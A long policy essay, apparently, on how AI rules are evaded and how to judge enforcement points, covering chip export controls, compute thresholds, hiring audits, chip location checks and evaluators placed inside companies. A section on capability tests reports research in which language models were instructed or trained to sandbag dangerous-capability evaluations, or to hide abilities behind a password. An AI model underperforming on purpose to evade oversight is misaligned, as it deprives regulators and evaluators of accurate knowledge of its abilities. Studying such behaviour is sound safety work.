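Defenders of SB 53 expected it to be incomplete. Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure is meant to produce evidence for better rules in the meantime. Something like this has happened since the break-in, although the disclosures that provided the evidence were voluntary. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and the Attorney General and a state senator have since introduced a stricter bill (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

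Published commitments are also useful to people outside government. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework was public. SB 53 turned that voluntary promise into a legal duty. In New York, researchers and campaigners compiled the lists that the city later used for its review. Courts can use disclosures too, since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance.

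Prosecutors can demand more information than the reporting rules require. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He can demand the details that the company's summary left out, but he knew to ask because the incident was already public.

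Employees may know about incidents that their firm hasn't reported. Under SB 53, a large developer must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and it can't punish those who report serious dangers. If one of them alleges retaliation, the employer has to disprove it, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). But the protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is covered.

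Relying on later enforcement gives firms a reason to disclose less now. New York's employers had most to fear from publishing the audits that a court would have found most useful. Lawmakers could promise not to use a disclosure against the company that made it, but applicants who had suffered discrimination would then lose evidence. California made its incident reports and internal-risk summaries confidential, which should make developers franker with the state but leaves journalists and courts with little information. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027. If developers judged that everything in 2026 fell below the threshold, as the office itself did with the Hugging Face break-in, the first summary will be nearly empty.

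## Judging an enforcement point before a rule is adopted

Many of the workarounds that officials encountered in New York, Brussels and Washington could have been predicted from the wording of the rules. Anyone who read Local Law 144 in 2021 could see that employers would decide whether it applied to them. So it should be possible to spot at least some weak enforcement points while a rule is still a draft and they are easy to move. Nobody has a proven method for doing this with AI rules, but a legal scholar, a group of AI researchers and some mathematicians who study smuggling routes have each supplied part of a method.

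### When a gatekeeper can stop anyone

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who were not the main offenders but could have prevented an offence by refusing to cooperate, such as the accountant of a fraudulent company. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

- Practicable penalties cannot deter the offenders themselves.
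- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
- Gatekeepers can prevent the offence reliably, whatever the offenders prefer and wherever else they can go.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect the offence at a reasonable cost.

AI chips easily meet the conditions about need, because an American court can do little to a buyer in Shenzhen and a dealer makes money by selling to him. Reliability is harder to achieve, because one dealer's refusal achieves nothing if another dealer sells to him instead.

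Kraakman also sorted gatekeepers by what they do. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches over a client through a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports to the authorities. A chip seller is mostly a bouncer, since it tends to lose track of the chip after the sale. A cloud provider could be a chaperone, because the chips stay in its building and it bills the customer for using them. Chaperoning is more work, though, and Kraakman counted the friction it causes with innocent customers as another drawback.

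Gatekeepers can also disappear. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Zittrain writes that the ruling had no practical effect on how people distributed and used that kind of software, because the newest programs often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. Officials face a similar problem with open-weight AI models, since anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model without anyone's permission.

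### What makes computing power easy to check

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) names four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs big data centres. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, in chips or operations. And its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, which control the steps that everyone else depends on. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, because people can easily copy and share them.

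These four are properties of hardware, and a rule benefits from all of them only if somebody checks the hardware. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is based on the amount of computation, but developers report that figure themselves, so the Commission gains little from data centres being large and chipmakers few. Officials also can't tell from the four properties whether a developer could do the same harm with less computing power.

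### The cheapest path left open

Mathematicians study that last problem as network interdiction. Israeli and Wood's *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (2002) examines a version in which one side takes the shortest route through a network. The other side has a limited budget for destroying links or making them longer, and tries to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) uses a network of smuggling routes as an example.

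For an AI rule, the length of a route is the money and time it takes to get a capability. The rule is worth only what it adds to the cheapest path that remains:

value of a rule = cost of the cheapest path with the rule − cost of the cheapest path without it

Suppose a developer can get the computing power it needs for a training run by buying chips directly for $100 million, renting them abroad for $120 million or having them smuggled in for $180 million. The government can ban direct sales. It can also restrict rentals, which would raise their price to $270 million because the developer would have to rent through front companies, or pursue smugglers, which would raise the price of smuggled chips to $260 million.

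| Measures in force | Buy | Rent | Smuggle | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $120m | $180m | $100m |
| Sales ban | Closed | $120m | $180m | $120m |
| Sales ban and smuggling crackdown | Closed | $120m | $260m | $120m |
| Sales ban and rental rule | Closed | $270m | $180m | $180m |
| All three | Closed | $270m | $260m | $260m |

The sales ban adds $20 million to the cost of the developer's run, even if nobody breaks it. While the developer can still rent, the smuggling crackdown adds nothing to that cost, however many smugglers the police catch. Once the rental rule is in force, the same crackdown adds $80 million. Officials therefore need to judge an enforcement point alongside the other rules in force, and they need to know the most the developer will pay. If that is $150 million, the run goes ahead at a higher cost under the sales ban alone but is prevented when the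 rental rule is added.

The example assumes that each path can carry everything the developer needs. But smugglers who can move 5,000 chips may not be able to move 100,000, so closing the larger paths can reduce the total number of chips the developer gets, even if smuggling stays cheap. Real path costs are also uncertain and differ between actors. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but most AI rules have few enough paths for an analyst to compare them by hand.

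Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, applied the idea to a country building its first nuclear weapons. They assumed the country would see what its opponents did and adapt its plans. It could choose among three technologies for enriching uranium, so blocking one might only push it to another. But one task appeared in all three, and it remained a weak point however much effort the opponents could make.

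They also warn against trusting intuition. Military planners typically assumed that the best target was a task on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. In one illustration, delaying any of those tasks held up the project by two weeks. Interdicting a twelve-week task off the critical path held it up by four weeks, because the task was delayed by six weeks and had only two to spare.

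### Six questions

Put together, these ideas suggest six questions to ask about a draft rule:

1. Does every practical path to the harm cross the enforcement point?
2. What would the riskiest actor use instead, and at what cost and delay?
3. Can the trigger change while the risk stays the same?
4. Who measures the trigger?
5. Does the gatekeeper gain by looking?
6. Does the proxy age faster than officials can amend the rule?

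The questions about paths come from work on interdiction, and the one about gatekeepers comes from Kraakman. The question about the trigger is included because Japanese carmakers added weight to their cars to get easier fuel targets. Sastry and colleagues' work is relevant to the questions about measurement and ageing.

An analyst should assess how the riskiest actor could respond, rather than the average one, and give numbers even if they are guesses. Others can check an estimate such as "a developer with chips in Malaysia could move the run within a week, at about a fifth more cost", while "firms may relocate" is no help to a legislator.

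A fair test of the questions uses only what people could have known when each rule appeared, because old rules are easy to judge in hindsight.

### The chip limits of October 2022

The government's own records already showed that renting computing power could avoid export controls. BIS (2009) had left cloud computing outside the export rules, reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user. The think tank Brookings had also explained, in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, that export control mainly addresses movement, whereas security and privacy are closely tied to access. A rule on shipping chips would therefore miss people who used them remotely.

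The weakness of end-user checks was also publicly known. In June 2022, CSET published an analysis of 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The military often bought finished systems from universities and private firms, and CSET warned that cracking down on middlemen would be difficult because chips were hard to track and the sellers were varied. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the new rule, describes an earlier failure. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but shell companies bought them instead, and one of the centres later built world-leading machines with the banned chips.

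CSET had proposed controls based on a chip's features instead of its buyer, and BIS took that approach. This removed the need to distinguish military customers in China from civilian ones, but it did not track chips that a dealer had sold in Singapore. CSET had also said such controls would need the support of allies. BIS (2022) did not plan to propose its limits to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, until the following year.

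The answer about the trigger was also bad. CSIS explained that the link-speed condition was meant to exempt chips for individual computers, such as games consoles. But a chip designer could see that slowing the links would exempt a data-centre chip too. The government had also written to Nvidia about the restrictions before publishing the rule. According to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, Nvidia's slower-linked A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. The rule therefore delayed buyers by weeks or months, at little cost to them.

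Compliance with the rule was easy to measure, since a chip's speed is on its data sheet and a laboratory can test it. Nvidia, the gatekeeper, had poor incentives because it lost money whenever it refused a customer, and CSIS quotes an estimate that it made 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. The limits can go out of date because chips improve quickly, but BIS can change them without waiting for Congress.

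SemiAnalysis' *China and USA Are Officially At Economic War*, written on the day of the rule, noted "a few loopholes and massive issues regarding actual enforcement". Someone who worked through the six questions that week would have predicted redesigned chips, smuggling and rentals, and all three followed. In May 2023, CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* cited a media report that a Chinese company had gained access to controlled chips through a cloud provider.

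The questions would probably have missed the importance of memory bandwidth, because few people in 2022 expected reasoning models.

### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act's threshold looked better in terms of the paths it covered. When the EU published the Act in July 2024, developers generally needed very large training runs to build the most capable models, so the enforcement point was at least on the main path to building them.

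A training-compute threshold might not keep tracking risk for long. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues called training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. They reported concerns that thresholds would need to change as algorithms and hardware improved, and that unforeseen enhancements might transform a model's abilities with little extra computation. Risk could therefore rise while the threshold stayed the same. The riskiest developer might be one with clever engineers and a modest budget, and staying under the threshold through efficiency would save it money.

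Developers measure their own training compute, and the Act does not require cloud providers to check the total. President Biden's 2023 order was stronger here because it also required reports on large computing clusters and covered foreign customers of cloud companies. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record the chip-hours each customer uses. In cooperative settings, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

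The compute threshold did worst on the question of how it would age. Sastry and colleagues showed that the training compute of notable models was doubling every six months. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in the two years between the Act's publication and the Commission's first chance to fine a developer of general-purpose models. The Commission can amend the threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically.

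An analyst in 2024 would therefore have expected the threshold to cover too many ordinary models and miss some efficient ones, which is roughly what happened. They might also have expected developers to stay below it on purpose, but nobody has documented that. A trigger that firms can change is a problem only if they gain enough from changing it.

### Local Law 144

New York's law applied only to tools that carried enough weight in an employer's decision. But a biased tool can affect applicants whether or not the employer calls it decisive, so the enforcement point missed some of the ways the harm could occur. Employers could also avoid the law at almost no cost by keeping the software and telling managers that they had the final say.

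Yew and colleagues also cite a precedent for this, from research on American medical-device regulation. A program can sometimes fall outside those rules if a medical professional is put in charge of reviewing its output. The relevant statute, the Cures Act, dates from 2016.

Employers decided for themselves whether they needed an audit, and the independent auditors came in only after an employer had accepted that it did. By Kraakman's standard, the auditor was therefore a gatekeeper that the employers most in need of stopping could avoid. Checking for bias could also hurt an employer in court. The law did better on durability, since comparing the selection rates of men and women will make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

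These answers suggested that very few audits would be published. When students later checked 391 employers, they found 18 audits, though the law may not have covered many of the employers without one.

### A control that held longer

Since 2019, after American pressure, the Netherlands has withheld the licence ASML needs to send its most advanced lithography machines to China. These machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML has never delivered one there.

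The control doesn't block every path, but a rule can still be worth a lot if the cheapest path left is slow and wasteful. Older machines can print fine circuits by making several passes over the same silicon, and Sastry and colleagues mention the advanced Huawei phone chip that a Chinese factory produced this way in 2023. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that the older tools could produce a still more advanced generation, even if it wasn't economically viable.

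The trigger is also very hard to change. Nvidia could turn an A100 into an A800 by slowing one part of it, but a lithography machine either uses extreme-ultraviolet light or it doesn't, and a machine without it can't do the same job. Other chipmaking equipment is harder to classify. SemiAnalysis objected that the American controls of October 2022 tried to separate tools for advanced chips from tools for older ones, when manufacturers often use the same tools for both. For example, the same machines could make both 64-layer and 232-layer memory chips.

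Measurement is very easy because ASML ships only a few dozen of these bus-sized machines a year. ASML would earn more by selling to China, so its incentives are no better than Nvidia's. But no rival could sell in its place, and the Dutch government decides whether to grant the licence. CSIS points out that governments also have leverage long after a sale, because chipmaking equipment depends on its supplier's engineers.

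Timing also helped. China expected wider controls, so it bought other chipmaking equipment far faster than it needed to. It could not stockpile EUV machines, because the control on them came before the first delivery.

As of December 2026, China still cannot buy an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, so it must build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even 2028 would be nine years after the Dutch government stopped the export licence, whereas Nvidia needed only months to get round the export limits of October 2022.

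### Marking the answers

The marks below are judgements, and another analyst might change several of them.

| Question | Chip limits, 2022 | 10²⁵ threshold, 2024 | Local Law 144, 2021 | EUV machines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all practical paths cross it? | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Are the alternatives slow and costly? | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Does the trigger resist change? | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
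| Can someone other than the firm measure it? | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Does the gatekeeper gain by looking? | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Can amendments keep up with the proxy? | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |

Adding up each column would be a mistake, because good marks elsewhere can't make up for an easy way around the enforcement point. The chip limits had an excellent system of measurement, but it was no use against a developer that rented the chips.

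Poor marks predict leakage, but leakage alone is not a reason to drop a rule. An official whose rule gets many poor marks should first look for a better place to check, then work out whether a leaky rule would be better than none.

### Attacking a draft on purpose

The question about the trigger is hard for the people who wrote a rule to answer, because they know what they meant by it. Computer-security teams have a similar problem with their own systems, so they hire people to break into them, which they call red teaming. Yew and colleagues red-teamed the EU's AI Act, and they cite an earlier exercise on California's SB 1047. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who compares legal loopholes to software vulnerabilities and tax advisers to the hackers who look for them.

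Their procedure would also work on a draft. Reviewers take each clause that decides whether the law applies and look for a change to the technology or the company that would satisfy the wording but leave the risk in place. Then they look for firms that have done something similar under another law. This second step is the most useful because it separates workarounds that have already been tried from hypothetical ones.

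The method misses illegal workarounds, so a review like theirs would have found the A800 but not the smuggling. Its results also depend on who takes part. Chip designers probably knew best how to get under the 2022 limits, but a company that expects to profit from a gap has little reason to mention it in a public consultation. A government could pay outside engineers for each workaround they find, as software companies pay for bug reports.

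Yew and colleagues did their review by hand. A language model could generate hundreds of candidate workarounds for a draft rule in an afternoon, though lawyers and engineers would still have to discard those that are illegal or cost more than complying. Testing such a tool on old rules would prove little, because a model that identifies the A800 as a workaround for the October 2022 rule was very likely trained on text about the A800. A fair test would use a draft that nobody has exploited yet. Companies could also run the same model on that draft.

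### Looking for crowds below a limit

Once a rule is in force, officials can check whether firms are adjusting to its trigger by using the test that Ito and Sallee applied to Japanese cars, which counts the excess of products just below a limit. Suppose a market has hundreds of products, and a smooth curve predicts ten in the band just below the limit. If officials find 25, the excess is 15, and chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 20,000 times if the products are independent of each other. Now suppose officials expect two frontier models in the band and find four. The count is again at least double the expected number, but chance would produce four or more about 14 per cent of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that firms were adjusting to the rule.

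Officials may also lack the data to tell whether developers are clustering just below a threshold. A European developer that stays below 10²⁵ operations doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission's records would miss those models. A simple reporting duty starting at a tenth of the threshold would fix that. Officials should also start collecting figures before the rule applies, to see whether developers already cluster at round numbers for ordinary budgeting reasons.

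Hiring audits are better suited to the test because researchers have hundreds of published impact ratios from New York. Many ratios between 0.80 and 0.82, with a gap just below the 0.8 warning line, would suggest that employers were adjusting their tools or withholding bad results. The test wouldn't show which, but an investigator would know which employers' records to request.

### Four cases and no track record

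The six questions fit the four rules well, but this is weak evidence because anyone choosing the questions now knows how the rules turned out. Coin tosses would correctly predict whether each of the four rules leaked one time in sixteen. The EUV control was included because it lasted, and other rules may have scored as well and failed, or scored poorly and worked.

The historical warnings are also a biased sample, because the analysts who were right about cloud computing in 2022 are much easier to find than those who predicted workarounds that never appeared. OpenAI's untested warning that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California shows how easy such predictions are to make.

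A track record would need forecasts that people write down before a rule takes effect, each with a date and a probability. In September 2022, an analyst could have given an 80 per cent chance that within a year a chip with the A100's full processing power would be legally on sale in China. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Such a chip did go on sale, so the analyst would have scored 0.04, compared with 0.64 if none had appeared. Somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

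A few dozen forecasts would show whether people who use the six questions forecast better than people who don't. BIS is taking comments on its remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, so some forecasts can still be written down before the final version.

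## What happens when a gap is closed

When BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800 in China, Nvidia designed the H20. Closing any gap can bring a response like this, so officials need to know what firms will probably do next as well as what the change will stop. They also need to know who will bear the burden, which often falls on people who never used the workaround.

| Repair | What it makes harder | Likely next path | Who pays |
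|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Smuggling new chips | Renting under another name | Foreign data centres |
| Thresholds based on company size | Dividing work among several models | Dividing it among several companies | Large developers |
| Triggers based on tested ability | Efficient training below a compute threshold | Scoring low on the test | Every developer that has to run the test |
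| General anti-avoidance clause | Changes made only to escape a rule | Changes that also have a business reason | Firms close to the line |
| Evaluators inside companies | Concealing risky internal work | Work the evaluators don't see | Developers that host them |

### Checking where a chip is

The leading way to detect smuggled chips is to measure how quickly they answer a message. A trusted "landmark" server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, considers such delay-based schemes the most promising approach.

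Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 2 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A late reply proves much less than a quick one, because the chip may be in China or the network may just be busy.

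The method is cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from IAPS that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, compared with the $55 million BIS was spending on all its enforcement in 2025.

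Estimates of the method's accuracy differ. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best, while the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports mandatory checks, gives about 50. Either is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The check also can't show who is using a chip, so a chip that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia would pass.

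The secret key is another weak point. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key, which would undermine the check. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

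Location checks would be more useful now than in 2025, when Chinese developers could rent chips instead of smuggling them. Under the November 2026 rule, a developer that could no longer smuggle chips would have to rent below the limit or through a front company. It could also keep using chips already smuggled, because new export conditions would not apply to them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make checks of this kind compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last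 lawmaker whose approval was needed. The Act is likely to pass, but it is not yet law, and the final text had not appeared by 4 December.

The version Huizenga offered to the House in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. A location check based on signal delay would qualify, but so would periodic inspections or regular statements from an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could record every exported chip's location and user, and could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any change to hardware.

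In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill does not require inspections to be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged deception of an inspector in the Supermicro case supports this objection. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. The bill first gave the department 180 days.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks are possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

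Nvidia then announced on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date and hasn't said what happens to companies that refuse.

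Much of the compliance work will fall on foreign buyers who have done nothing wrong. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, said that customers who had passed every background check now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Under Huizenga's text, an American cloud company could satisfy the law by vouching for its own chips, but a Malaysian rival could do so only if the department judged it reliable.

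Honest buyers could also benefit. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that a blanket ban has to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers. If chips have mechanisms that verify their location, officials have less need to restrict a whole country. Huizenga's text calls for the department to consider looser rules for exports with these mechanisms.

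### Counting the company instead of the model

A developer below a compute threshold may still have a huge research programme, spread over several models or hidden in a teacher model that it never releases. A threshold based on the whole company's spending would cover it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating companies rather than individual models. If the threshold were $1 billion a year of spending on AI research, a company that spent $1.5 billion a year on five models would be covered, even if no single model cost more than $300 million.

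California's SB 53 partly closes the gap by basing its heaviest duties on revenue as well as compute. But a start-up can raise $2 billion from investors and have no revenue, so spending is the better measure of a company's resources.

Firms respond to size thresholds. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French companies cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. A frontier developer is unlikely to stop growing to reduce its paperwork, but it might pay a legally separate company to do the training. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a similar tactic, in which large platforms split up their services to stay under its thresholds.

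Size thresholds put the cost on companies that can afford it, but they miss small developers that build capable models on a modest budget. They could also cover a large company whose models are harmless. Adding a second condition to the law would prevent that, but it would also give firms another threshold to stay under.

### Testing what the model can do

A rule could instead apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, such as completing a simulated cyberattack. A developer could then no longer escape the rule by training more efficiently. But ability is harder to measure than computation, and the developer would want its model to score low.

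A developer that tests half-heartedly could truthfully report that its model is below the rule's threshold. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts, and the rule applies at 50 per cent. With one attempt, the model scores 10 per cent. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, which is above the threshold. Better tools and instructions would also raise the score.

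Deliberate cheating is also possible. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that instructions could make leading language models do worse on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on general tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples often restored the ability, so outside testers would have a fair chance of finding it if the developer let them retrain the model.

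A test also comes later than a compute estimate, and Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment. The two triggers can be combined, with a fairly low compute threshold determining which developers have to let outsiders test their models, and the test results determining which models get the heavier duties. This would spare small developers the cost of testing, but a developer far below the compute threshold could still escape the heavier duties.

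### Clauses against avoidance itself

Tax authorities have faced lawful workarounds for much longer than AI regulators, and many countries now have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority disregard avoidance schemes that no specific rule forbids. Canada adopted one in 1988. Canadian courts ask whether the arrangement produced a tax benefit, whether the company had a genuine main purpose other than that benefit, and whether the result abused the provisions the arrangement relied on.

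The Canadian rule has worked, though not reliably. By 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada had decided six cases under it, and the government had won four. One of the two it lost, *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg* (2021), resembles the AI cases about choice of jurisdiction. Investors had moved their holding in a Canadian energy business to a Luxembourg company, which sold it in 2013 at a gain of more than $380 million and claimed an exemption under a tax treaty. Eight years after the sale, the court found no abuse, because Canada had agreed to a treaty that let such companies claim the exemption. Canada strengthened the rule in 2024 and added a penalty. Court records don't include any schemes that companies abandoned because of the rule, so it may have achieved more than the government's wins in court.

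An AI regulator could use such a clause against a developer that split a training run in two for no technical reason. It would be much less useful against distillation, which saves money whether or not there is a threshold. Developers would also learn to document their business reasons. The H800 would have been a hard case too, because a court might have decided that BIS meant to allow chips below its limit.

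Firms near the line would have to pay for legal advice or stay further away from it than the law requires. Officials could reduce this burden by ruling on plans in advance, as tax authorities often do, but that takes staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

Many of these repairs depend on facts that only the developer has, such as why it stopped a training run or how hard it tried on a test. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

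This helps most with models that a developer uses only internally. The developer could respond by doing sensitive work outside the agreed scope or by ending the arrangement, which is voluntary. Developers that never invite anyone in are unaffected.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

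Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, a precedent that is only partly encouraging. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners in the biggest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but a review David Beim led for it in 2009 found that its supervisors had been too deferential. Evaluators who rely on a developer for access, and perhaps for their next job, could become too deferential as well. Rotating them between companies would help, though they would need time to learn how each new company works.

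### The case against more patches

Critics argue that successive repairs make the rules too complicated for anyone but large firms with lawyers. The chip controls support this argument. In October 2022 an exporter could tell from two numbers whether the new limits covered a chip. By December 2026 it may also need to know the chip's performance density and memory bandwidth, the number of transistors in the package, the quantity sold in the United States and the nationality of a data centre's tenants. Honest firms have to work all this out immediately, while smugglers can ignore it until somebody investigates.

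The usual reply is that finance and tax rules change constantly, and no one proposes abolishing banking supervision because banks adapt to it. A rule that never changed would become easier to work around each year, so Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the EU's compute threshold.

But the banking record also shows the drawback of longer rules. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, counted 30 pages in the first international agreement on bank capital, from 1988, and 616 in the third. Among about 100 large banks from before the financial crisis, they found that a simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted failure better than the official measure, which weighted each asset by its estimated risk. Frequent rule changes are normal, but they don't have to make the rules longer each time. When BIS revised the US export rules in 2023, it avoided this in one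 respect by removing the condition about links between chips instead of adding an exception for the H800.

Chatham House expects firms to get round any single control, so it suggests combining compute thresholds with limits on how people query advanced models and checks on who uses them through the cloud. Three layers are harder to get round than one if a developer has to pass through all of them, but someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home doesn't pass through any.

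### Repealing a rule

If no affordable repair would reach the actors who account for most of the risk, governments can repeal the rule, which would end the compliance costs and free officials for other work. The AI Diffusion Rule was a reasonable candidate for repeal. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* objected that it harmed countries such as India and Malaysia, whose AI plans depended on getting more computing power. Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026.

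Repeal can also remove useful provisions. Here it would have removed the licence requirement behind the foundry rule and the chip import caps that would have shrunk the rental market. Even so, a clean repeal would probably have been better than leaving exporters confused by an unenforced rule.

The case for repealing New York's Local Law 144 is weaker. Repeal would save some employers the cost of an audit, and ordinary discrimination law would still protect applicants. But the city has only just begun to strengthen enforcement, and repeal would end the duty to publish audits, which provide some of the little information researchers and applicants have about hiring software.

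Legislators can sometimes keep the part of a rule that provides information and drop the rest. The EU could, for example, require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations to notify the Commission, but reserve the heavier duties for the most capable models. Legislators could also give a rule an expiry date, so that it ends unless the agency can show what it has achieved, but firms would then know how long they had to wait for it to expire.
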